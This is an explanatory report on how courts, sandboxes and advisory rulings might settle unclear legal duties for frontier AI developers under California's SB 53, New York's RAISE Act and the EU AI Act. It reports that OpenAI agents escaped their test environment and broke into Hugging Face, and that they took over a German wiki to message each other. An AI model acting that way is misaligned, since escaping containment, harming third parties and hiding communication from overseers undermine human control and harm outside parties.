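# Test cases, sandboxes and advance rulings as ways to settle unclear rules for frontier AI

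## Unclear duties for frontier AI developers and the ways to get an answer

Test cases, regulatory sandboxes and advance rulings are ways to get a court or an agency to decide how an unclear legal rule applies to a new activity. They are needed when a technology changes faster than the rules around it. A firm may want to sell something that no statute mentions, or a campaigner may believe that an old statute already forbids it, but no authority has decided the matter. They can wait for a decision or bring about a situation that forces one. Where they do this may affect the result, so some litigants and firms practise forum shopping, which means choosing the court, judge, agency or country most likely to give the answer they want.

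Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now in this position. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, follows in January 2027. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers under the EU's AI Act in August 2026. Courts have had little time to interpret any of these laws, and the wording leaves real doubt on three points:

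- The liability question: is a developer liable when its AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself, such as running commands on a computer) harms a stranger without having been told to?
- The disclosure question: must a developer report a loss of control that happens during internal testing, and in what detail?
- The deployment question: do duties tied to deploying a model, or placing it on the market, cover a model used only inside the company?

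All three stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Why the rules are unclear

Some of the doubt comes from undefined terms. The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines twelve terms, including "property". It does not define "loss of control", although a reporting duty depends on that phrase.

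Product liability law developed around physical goods, so it is unclear whether an AI model counts as a product. The answer matters because this law can hold manufacturers liable on stricter terms than ordinary negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little case law on software, and the most common view appeared to be that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one. On that view, the same model might be a product when built into a car but not when used in a browser.

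Regulators' jurisdictions also overlap. If an AI agent escapes a test in San Francisco and damages a company in Europe, the event may concern California's Office of Emergency Services, its Attorney General, a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services and the European Commission's AI Office. Each has its own deadline, and none can settle the question for the others.

Legislators sometimes leave gaps on purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is an attempt to avoid this dilemma by having developers design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the state checks their claims. As a result, the law specifies precisely which documents must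 exist but only loosely what they must contain.

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) defend some vagueness in the law on principle in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*. Under the AI Act, for example, standards and guidance have to turn a general obligation in the statute into a test that an engineer can run. The paper argues that nobody can finish this work in advance, because regulators learn what a requirement means by watching firms try to meet it. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues still want legal certainty in the long term, but they worry about settling the question too soon. In a related argument for negligence law, van der Merwe and colleagues say that a court judging each case after the harm can assess a developer's care against the technology of the day, while a regulator has to keep rewriting its requirements.

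Firms bear much of the burden of unclear duties. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite surveys that link the uncertainty to hesitant investment, uneven readiness to comply and fragmented approaches to risk. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) makes a similar argument about small companies, which cannot keep a compliance department to work out what "unreasonable risk" means in each state. It also doubts that judges and state attorneys general have the expertise to fill the gaps well, and calls on Congress to prevent fifty separate state regimes.

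A more damaging objection is that, even on the defenders' premise, vagueness is useful only if cases and reports arrive to resolve it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that a developer must already know a great deal about an incident to tell whether SB 53 requires a report, yet reporting is meant to produce that knowledge. If developers don't report because they are unsure whether they have to, the regulator learns nothing. Tort law has a similar weakness because, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before judgment. An unclear rule can stay unclear for a long time unless somebody takes the question to an authority that has to answer it.

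### Six routes and four measures

There are six main ways of doing that. Strategic litigation means bringing lawsuits to change or clarify the law, beyond winning for the plaintiff; its usual instrument is the test case, a lawsuit that someone brings or chooses mainly to obtain a ruling that will guide others. Regulators arrange test cases of their own, for instance by picking a defendant whose conduct raises the unclear point. A constructed application is a filing to an authority, such as a patent office, which the applicant designs so that either a grant or a refusal decides an open legal question. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with some rules relaxed. A no-action letter is a statement by an agency or its staff that it does not intend to act against described conduct. An advisory opinion is a formal statement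 by an authority of how the law applies to described facts, given before any dispute. (The US Justice Department has a narrower relative, the business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a proposed business plan under antitrust law.)

A useful comparison of these routes covers whom the answer binds, how long it takes, who pays and carries the risk, and what facts become public.

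An answer binds different people depending on where it comes from. Courts in the United States follow precedent, so an appeal court's published ruling on a point of law generally binds the courts below it. Other courts may adopt its reasoning or ignore it. A trial judge's ruling generally binds only the parties, and a settlement creates no precedent. Each state also has its own tort law. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could diverge on AI as they have on whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings, so a ruling in California may leave the question open in New York.

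An agency's guidance tells a company how the agency will probably apply a statute, but unlike the statute, it does not bind courts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose AI models as providing legal certainty, while Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that they are non-binding, though they will guide enforcement. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The 10^23 figure is the Commission's own reading of a statutory definition that contains no number. A developer whose model falls just below it can expect the Commission to leave it alone, but a court might draw the line elsewhere.

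The routes differ in speed, cost, risk and how much they make public. A tort claim can take several years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, while an agency can answer a letter without waiting for a trial or an appeal. A damages suit needs an injured person willing to pursue it, and it exposes the defendant to a judgment for conduct that may have seemed lawful at the time. In a sandbox, the customers who try the product bear part of the risk. A lawsuit can put a company's internal documents on the public record if the parties do not settle first. Reports to a regulator may stay private. California, for example, exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law, and from January 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

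Whether an answer comes before or after the conduct matters, apart from how quickly it comes. A firm that gets an answer before it acts can change its plan, but the authority is judging a description, so the answer is only as good as that description. A court deciding a claim afterward has facts that both sides have contested, but by then someone has been harmed and the developer has had to guess at the rule.

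### The laws as they stand

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The law centers on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

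The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one with group revenues above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. When it deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the portal for doing so. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but does not face a fine under it.

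New York adopted much of this wording. The governor signed the current version on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). An earlier draft, which AI Frontiers described in June 2025, had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* cuts these to $1 million and $3 million and rules out any private right to sue for violations. It gives the new office a general power to make rules, including additional reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53, though it may make regulations that accept equivalent federal reporting rules. The California Department of Technology's yearly review of definitions does not cover "critical safety incident". Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, with the same definition of a reportable incident.

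In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which covers the most capable models, must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the Commission interprets to include loss of control over the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes the duty in Article 55 to report serious incidents, and the deadlines in the voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". If these fail, it can demand documents and access to models, require corrective measures, seek a model's withdrawal from the market, or impose a fine.

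| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties apply; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
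| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, applies to lawsuits and imposes no reporting duties. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

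As of autumn 2026, no federal statute had displaced these state laws, and Mission Local reported in September that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order does not repeal a state statute. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, so a future act of Congress could remove some or all of its duties. There is also pressure to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it.

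### The liability question

Tort law already applies to AI developers. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property they foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not depend on a contract, so a stranger can rely on it. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues considered a hypothetical case in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. They concluded only that it was plausible the developer would be liable.

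Courts have decided little, if anything, about what reasonable care requires of a company that builds general-purpose models. A plaintiff generally cannot recover for an unforeseeable injury, but judges have some freedom in deciding what counts as foreseeable, and they sometimes use it to avoid a result that seems unfair. Strict liability, which applies no matter how careful the defendant was, covers abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a populated area. Developing frontier models could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous.

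Section 1714.46 bars a developer from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but the developer may still argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent with this task would do what it did. These will often be nearly the same argument, so a court will have to decide how much of the barred defence a developer can still raise as an argument about foreseeability. New York's RAISE Act has no such bar. It preserves a large developer's freedom to contend that another person, entity "or factor" was responsible for a harm, which leaves room to argue that the model's own unexpected behaviour was such a factor.

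It is also unclear how much the safety statutes help an injured third party. Courts often treat breaking a statute as strong evidence of negligence if the legislature meant it to protect people against that sort of harm. SB 53 is mostly about disclosure, though its findings refer to developers "taking due care". A defendant would also argue that a late report did not cause the break-in. Legislators could settle liability themselves. A Rhode Island bill that AI Frontiers described in 2025 would make developers pay for injuries to non-users whenever the AI's conduct would count as negligent or intentional in a human, however careful the developer had been.

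### The disclosure question

Under SB 53's loss-of-control clause, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The clause doesn't cover a model that escapes its test environment and damages only computers.

Other clauses might still cover it. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred also counts, but a risk is catastrophic only if it meets the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. That leaves the deception clause, the only one that requires no actual harm. It applies to a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The conduct must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic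 risk".

Nearly every phrase in that clause is open to argument. Arnold and Llerena apply it to the Hugging Face breach and ask whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means of solving the task. They also ask whether an evaluation meant to elicit hacking skill was meant to elicit "this behavior", if the behaviour was an attack on a real company. They think the requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, since the harm was small, and conclude that the duty to report arguably did not apply. A state emergency-services official was firmer, telling a legislative hearing in August 2026 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reported. That is one agency's view of one set of facts. A court could disagree, and so could New York's office, which will have the power to make rules when it begins work on the same definition.

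California's reporting form must record whether an incident was associated with internal use, so the drafters clearly had internal incidents in mind. Apart from that, the form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The quarterly summaries of internal risk could add more detail, but they cover "any assessment" the developer makes, with no minimum content. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of duty rewards a company for assessing less.

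European law has a similar gap. The Next Web noted that nobody showed any measurable harm when OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki to pass messages to each other, and that the code of practice has no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour without consequences. OpenAI filed a report anyway, but the Commission has not disclosed when it arrived, so the case gives little guidance on what "without undue delay" means.

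### The deployment question

Under California's SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless it does so primarily for development or evaluation. A developer that keeps a model to itself therefore owes no transparency report for it. SB 53 defines "affiliate" but does not specify whether an affiliate is a third party, so it is unclear whether sharing a model with a sister company is deployment. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but the law does not define "extensively". New York defines "deploy" the same way but adds a registration duty that does not depend on deployment. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

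The EU position is much less settled. Article 55 duties apply once a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. If release is the trigger, a company could run its most capable model for months without any of these duties. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before the public had access, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025).

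Pistillo calls the Act's coverage of internal deployment "an open question" and sets out the textual arguments on each side. The Act applies to providers who put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for one's own use. But that definition concerns systems, while the duties for general-purpose models depend on placing a model on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the model duties should not apply where a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. This suggests that the duties may apply to internal use that is essential to a product, which could include using a model to write the code for its commercial successor.

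Two exclusions weigh against this reading. One covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The other covers models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo gives the second particular attention because the internal use that worries people most is AI doing AI research. The Commission can issue guidance on whether research towards a commercial product is "scientific" in the required sense, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question with binding effect, and only if someone brings a case.

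## How a test case is built and what courts will hear

Lawyers who build a test case start with a legal question and then look for a client, an opponent and facts that will oblige a court to answer it, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit the question usually arises from a harm somebody has already suffered. Some of the people behind current lawsuits over AI work this way. The Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* describes the suits the center helped launch against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google as attempts to set precedents on matters such as product liability and AI design.

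### From a question to a binding answer

Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, the challenge to patents on human genes, went through every stage of a test case. Lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union and the Public Patent Foundation began with a question no court had directly answered, whether a company can patent a human gene by isolating it from the body. They found a concrete injury in genetic testing for breast and ovarian cancer risk. Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which certain mutations greatly raise that risk, and had used the patents to stop other laboratories from testing patients. This made it the obvious defendant. About twenty plaintiffs joined, including medical associations, researchers, and women who could not afford Myriad's test or get a second opinion on its result.

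The lawyers filed in federal court in Manhattan in 2009 (choosing the court is itself a tactic). They asked the court to declare the patents invalid and sought no damages, so Myriad had no money claim to pay off. The judge refused to dismiss the suit and in 2010 ruled for the plaintiffs, but no other court had to follow that ruling.

The case nearly failed on appeal because the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, held that only one plaintiff had standing. Two researchers whom Myriad had forced to stop testing had said they would "consider" starting again if the patents fell, which the judges thought too vague. Harry Ostrer, a geneticist whom Myriad had also approached about a licence, had said he would start at once. His statement allowed the court to consider the patents, and it upheld those on isolated genes, so the first ruling that bound other courts went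 against the plaintiffs. They took the case to the Supreme Court, which held unanimously in 2013 that nobody can patent a naturally occurring stretch of DNA merely by isolating it, although synthetic DNA copied from a gene's working instructions can qualify. Rival laboratories announced BRCA tests the same day.

An appeal is the first step that can produce a binding answer, and only if the court publishes its opinion. California's Court of Appeal leaves most of its opinions unpublished, and court rules generally bar lawyers from citing those as precedent. A federal court's reading of a California statute does not bind California courts either. Settling what "loss of control" means in SB 53 therefore requires a published opinion from a California appeal court, ideally the state's Supreme Court.

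No one had to search for a plaintiff in Diamond v. Chakrabarty, an earlier biotechnology case. Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, applied in 1972 for a patent on a bacterium he had engineered to break down crude oil. The examiner allowed his claims to the method of making it but refused his claims to the bacterium itself, reasoning that living things were not patentable. The refusal gave Chakrabarty an injury, an opponent and a question of law with no facts in dispute. In 1980 the Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that a living organism made by humans can be patented. The patent office had argued that Congress should decide the matter, and the majority replied that Congress had written a broad statute and was free to narrow it. The decision came eight years after Chakrabarty applied, while the gene patent case took four.

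### Staged facts and staged opponents

Article III of the US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". In practice, the parties must be real opponents, which limits how much of a lawsuit its designers can arrange.

Congress tried to arrange a test case in 1907. It passed an act authorising four named Cherokee citizens to sue the United States over whether later statutes about Cherokee land were constitutional. The act told the courts to give the suits priority and provided for the lawyers' fees out of Cherokee funds held in the Treasury if the challengers won. In *Muskrat v. United States* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered the suits dismissed. The United States was the defendant in name, but it had no interest opposed to the plaintiffs', and a judgment would not have bound the private parties whose rights were at stake. The justices regarded the suits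 as a request for advice, which the Court had refused to give since 1793, when President Washington's government asked for its views on treaties and the law of nations. Congress therefore cannot settle an unclear AI statute by arranging a federal lawsuit over its validity.

Private parties have tried it too. In United States v. Johnson (1943), a tenant sued a landlord for charging more than wartime rent control allowed, and the trial judge struck down the rent control law. It then emerged that the tenant had sued under a false name at the landlord's request. The landlord's lawyer had found the tenant a lawyer, whom the tenant never met, and the tenant learned from a newspaper how much money the suit demanded. The facts about the rent were real, and the Government did not claim otherwise, but the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the judgment as collusive because the landlord had controlled both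 sides of the case.

Courts are far more willing to hear a plaintiff who sets up the facts but faces real opposition. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered "testers", people who pose as customers to find out whether a business breaks the law. Sylvia Coleman, a Black woman, asked about apartments she did not intend to rent, expecting the agent to lie. The Court held that she could still sue, because the Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing, and a lie violates that right whether or not the listener intends to rent.

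Havens depends on the wording of that statute. A researcher who provoked an AI agent into misbehaving would closely resemble Coleman, but SB 53 gives members of the public no comparable personal right, so the researcher would have to show some other injury. Whether testers can sue under other statutes is also unsettled. In 2023 the Supreme Court took up the case of a woman who had sued hundreds of hotels over missing accessibility information without planning to stay in them, but dismissed it as moot because she had withdrawn her claims.

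### Suing before the penalty

A company unsure whether a rule covers its plans would rather find out without breaking it. The Declaratory Judgment Act lets a federal court state the parties' rights before either has broken any duty, if they have a genuine dispute. For years, courts disagreed over how imminent the threat of legal action had to be.

The drug maker MedImmune had licensed technology from Genentech, which later obtained a new patent and wrote that MedImmune owed royalties on its drug Synagis. MedImmune thought the patent was invalid, but refusing to pay would have risked triple damages and a ban on a product that brought in more than 80 percent of its sales revenue, so it paid under protest and sued. Under the Federal Circuit's rule, a licensee who kept paying had no reason to fear a lawsuit and therefore had no dispute. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Medimmune,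 Inc. v. Genentech, Inc* (2007). According to Stanford CIS (2007), the Court reasoned that payment under a serious threat is coerced, and that coerced compliance does not end the dispute. The opinion still requires a "real and substantial" disagreement, not a request for advice about "a hypothetical state of facts", in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *MedImmune Challenge to Genentech Patent Permitted to Continue*.

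The U.S. Supreme Court similarly relaxed its approach to government penalties in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). Ohio had made it a crime to lie about a candidate during an election campaign. A group called the Susan B. Anthony List accused a congressman of having voted for taxpayer-funded abortion, and he complained to the state elections commission but dropped the matter after losing his seat. The group wanted to repeat the accusation in later elections. Under the Court's test, a plaintiff may bring a pre-enforcement challenge if it intends to do something arguably protected by the Constitution, the statute forbids it, and there is a credible threat of prosecution. According to SCOTUSblog, the vote was 9–0 and the earlier complaint against the group carried weight. On remand, the lower courts struck down the Ohio law.

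AI companies have begun to use pre-enforcement challenges to attack statutes outright, but such challenges are an awkward way to find out what a statute means. To get a ruling on SB 53's reporting duty, a developer would have to plead that it plans to withhold a report that the law arguably requires, and that the Attorney General is likely to sue it for doing so. Few companies would want that on the public record. MedImmune suggests that a developer could avoid that admission by filing the report under protest and asking a court to declare that it did not have to. The dispute would remain live only if the duty recurred, as the duty to file quarterly summaries of internal risk does. A developer could also bring either kind of claim in California's courts, which Article III does not bind, though they too require an actual controversy before declaring anyone's rights.

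### Groups that spend money on a problem

Advocacy groups often have the expertise and patience for a test case but lack the injury needed to sue. A group can argue that the defendant's conduct forced it to spend staff time and money, and that this expense is the injury. Federal courts accepted versions of this argument for decades, relying on a part of Havens that let a housing organisation sue alongside Coleman.

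Four medical associations and several doctors who opposed abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to loosen its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The associations claimed they were injured by the cost of running their own studies, petitioning the agency and educating the public. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. A plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can put right, and the Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against the defendant. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that *Havens* involved a business interest, because the organisation there ran a housing counselling service and the landlord had given its employees false information. Supporters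 had also argued that if the associations could not sue, perhaps nobody could, but the Court answered that some disputes belong to the political process.

California had gone the other way eleven months earlier. Its unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue over any "unlawful" business practice, which in effect borrows the rules of other statutes, but only if they have lost money or property. The California Medical Association sued the insurer Aetna for pressing doctors not to refer patients outside its network. Aetna's policy did not apply to the association itself, but the association estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours on the problem, advising doctors, writing to regulators and preparing a three-page guide. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023), a unanimous state Supreme Court held that this could be enough, because salaried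 time has value and those hours were lost to other work. The group must have had its mission before the dispute, and the costs of preparing the lawsuit do not count.

A safety organisation might try to sue a frontier developer in a California court under the state's unfair competition law, arguing that a breach of SB 53 is an unlawful business practice. The developer would object that the legislature let only the Attorney General seek penalties under SB 53. The organisation would reply that it wants an injunction, not a penalty, and that the unfair competition law exists partly to let private parties sue over breaches of statutes that give them no claim of their own. A court could accept either argument. Even if the organisation won, it would receive little money, because the unfair competition law provides for injunctions and restitution but not for damages or attorney's fees.

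The Aetna ruling is also vulnerable because Justice Evans relied on the persuasive authority of federal cases that followed Havens, and the 2004 ballot measure that tightened the California law expressly referred to standing under the federal Constitution. Later defendants can now argue that California should follow the federal courts in narrowing the rule. But the holding interprets a state statute, so it remains the law in California until the state's Supreme Court or its voters change it.

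### Why the best cases often settle

A plaintiff with standing and a good question still has to get to judgment. George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out the standard account of which disputes do in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning. Settlement is cheaper than trial, so they settle unless the plaintiff is much more optimistic than the defendant. In symbols, they go to trial only if

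(Pp − Pd) × J > C − S

where Pp and Pd are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance, J is the amount at stake, C is the two sides' combined cost of trial and S their combined cost of settling. Clear cases settle because both sides can see who would win. The doubtful ones go to trial, and if the stakes are equal, Priest and Klein predicted, plaintiffs should win about half of them. Theodore Eisenberg tested that prediction in 1990 and found that win rates varied too much between types of case for it to hold in general. The idea that tried cases are an unrepresentative sample has lasted better.

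On this account, unclear law should produce many judgments, but unequal stakes prevent this. Suppose a claim is worth $1 million, a trial would cost each side $100,000, and settling costs nothing. The plaintiff estimates a 70 percent chance of winning and will accept anything above $600,000. The developer estimates the plaintiff's chance at 40 percent and will pay up to $500,000, so they go to trial. Now suppose the developer also expects a bad precedent to cost it $5 million in later claims. It will then pay up to $2.5 million, more than the claim is worth, so the case settles and the legal question stays open.

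Marc Galanter had described the same pattern ten years earlier in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He distinguished "one-shotters", who go to court once and care about the result, from "repeat players", such as insurers, who expect to return and care about the rule. Repeat players settle cases they expect to produce an unfavourable rule and fight those they expect to produce a favourable one. Over time the published law comes to favour them, even if every judge is impartial. Frontier AI developers are repeat players, while a person whose files an AI agent has deleted is a one-shotter.

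A test case survives if the plaintiff also cares about the rule. In the example, a plaintiff who valued the precedent at $5 million would hold out for more than $4 million, and the case would go to trial. But an organisation that funds a lawsuit cannot refuse an offer on its client's behalf, because professional rules leave the decision to settle with the client. Lawyers therefore look for plaintiffs who have reasons other than money for suing, or ask for relief that money cannot replace. Federal courts often will not accept as plaintiffs the organisations most likely to turn down a generous offer. A defendant can also sometimes end the case without the plaintiff's agreement. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to one of Nike's trademarks because Nike had promised never to enforce it against the challenger.

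### Losing, and who can repair the damage

The main objection to forcing an answer is that the answer may be wrong. In 1892 a citizens' committee in New Orleans picked Homer Plessy to challenge a Louisiana law that segregated railway carriages, and arranged his arrest with the railway's knowledge. The case was carefully built and led to a real prosecution, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1896, and "separate but equal" remained the constitutional rule until 1954. On a smaller scale, a plaintiff with a weak case could obtain a published ruling that a developer cannot foresee what its agents do without instructions, and later victims with much better evidence would have to argue around it.

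Defenders of test cases reply that a loss can move legislators. The best modern example is Kelo v. City of New London (2005), in which the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, represented homeowners whose land a city wanted for private redevelopment. The homeowners lost by one vote, and more than forty states then tightened their laws on compulsory purchase. But the homeowners had still lost, and the legal scholar Ilya Somin has argued that many of the reforms changed little in practice. A loss is also less likely to move legislators when the public does not mind the outcome. Voters can easily understand losing a house to a developer, but they are unlikely to mobilize over a narrow reading of "critical safety incident".

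Federal agencies used to be able to repair some of the damage. Under the 1984 Chevron doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and an agency could sometimes adopt a new reading even after a court had chosen a different one. The Supreme Court ended this in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), a test case that public-interest lawyers brought for family fishing companies. It held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still draw on an agency's view, particularly if the agency formed it when the statute was new and has kept to it, and Congress may still expressly give an agency discretion. Otherwise a court's reading now stands until a higher court or Congress changes it, so winning or losing a federal test case matters more.

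Loper Bright interprets a federal statute on administrative procedure, so it does not control how state courts treat state agencies. California courts already give an agency's interpretation more or less weight depending on the agency's expertise, care and consistency. The state official's remark at a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report would probably carry little weight, and a considered written interpretation from the same office would carry more.

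### The European shortcut

In the European Union, a question can reach the highest court without an appeal. Any national court that needs an interpretation of EU law to decide a case may pause the case and refer the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and a court of last resort generally must. The Court of Justice interprets the law, and the national court applies that interpretation to the parties. The interpretation also binds other national courts that face the same question. The parties can ask the judge to refer a question but cannot refer one themselves.

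The first reference about generative AI is Like Company v Google (C-250/25). Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google in a Budapest regional court, alleging that Google had trained its models on the publisher's news articles and that its chatbot Gemini had reproduced them in its answers. The Hungarian judge referred four questions, two about training and two about the answers. The Grand Chamber, a panel of fifteen judges that sits in important cases, heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm acting for Google. On 3 November Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion, which proposes a solution but does not bind the judges. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

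Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the Court to refuse the two questions about training, which are probably the ones the AI industry most wants answered. He considered them hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on this publisher's articles, and because he did not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. He discussed them anyway, calling some of his views provisional, and concluded that an existing copyright exception for text and data mining generally permits training. He was less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers. According to the press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), Gemini may infringe the right if it gets around a paywall, or if its answer reproduces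 an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible measures to prevent it.

The bar on hypothetical questions serves much of the same purpose as Article III in the United States, and the Court of Justice has also turned away a contrived dispute like the one in Johnson. In Foglia v Novello, around 1980, an Italian wine merchant and his customer asked an Italian court to decide who should bear a French tax that both thought unlawful. The Court of Justice twice declined to answer the Italian court's questions because the two had contrived the dispute to attack French law. Like Company v Google has a more ordinary problem, since the dispute is genuine but Like Company's evidence did not reach the question it wanted answered.

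The Commission directly enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so national judges may rarely need to interpret them. The deployment question would most likely reach Luxembourg if the Commission fined a developer over a model used only inside the company and the developer challenged the fine in the General Court, with a further appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A business damaged by such a model could get there sooner by suing for compensation in a national court and relying on a breach of Article 55. The judge would then have a reason to ask the Court of Justice whether Article 55 applied at all, provided that national law let the business rely on it.

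## Lawsuits against AI developers

American lawsuits over harm from AI systems have not got as far as Like Company v Google. Most are still before trial judges, and the best-known ruling came in a case that has since settled. Most of the suits are against OpenAI, and the plaintiffs include bereaved families, nonprofits and ten state attorneys general.

### Whether a chatbot is a product and its output speech

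Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented personalities. That October she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders and later hired them back. The defendants asked Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, to dismiss the case. To succeed, they had to show that Garcia would lose even if everything she alleged was true.

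In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead. She accepted that words and ideas are not usually products, but held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. Google employees had allegedly studied the dangers of Google's own chatbot model years earlier, and the judge held that this could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective.

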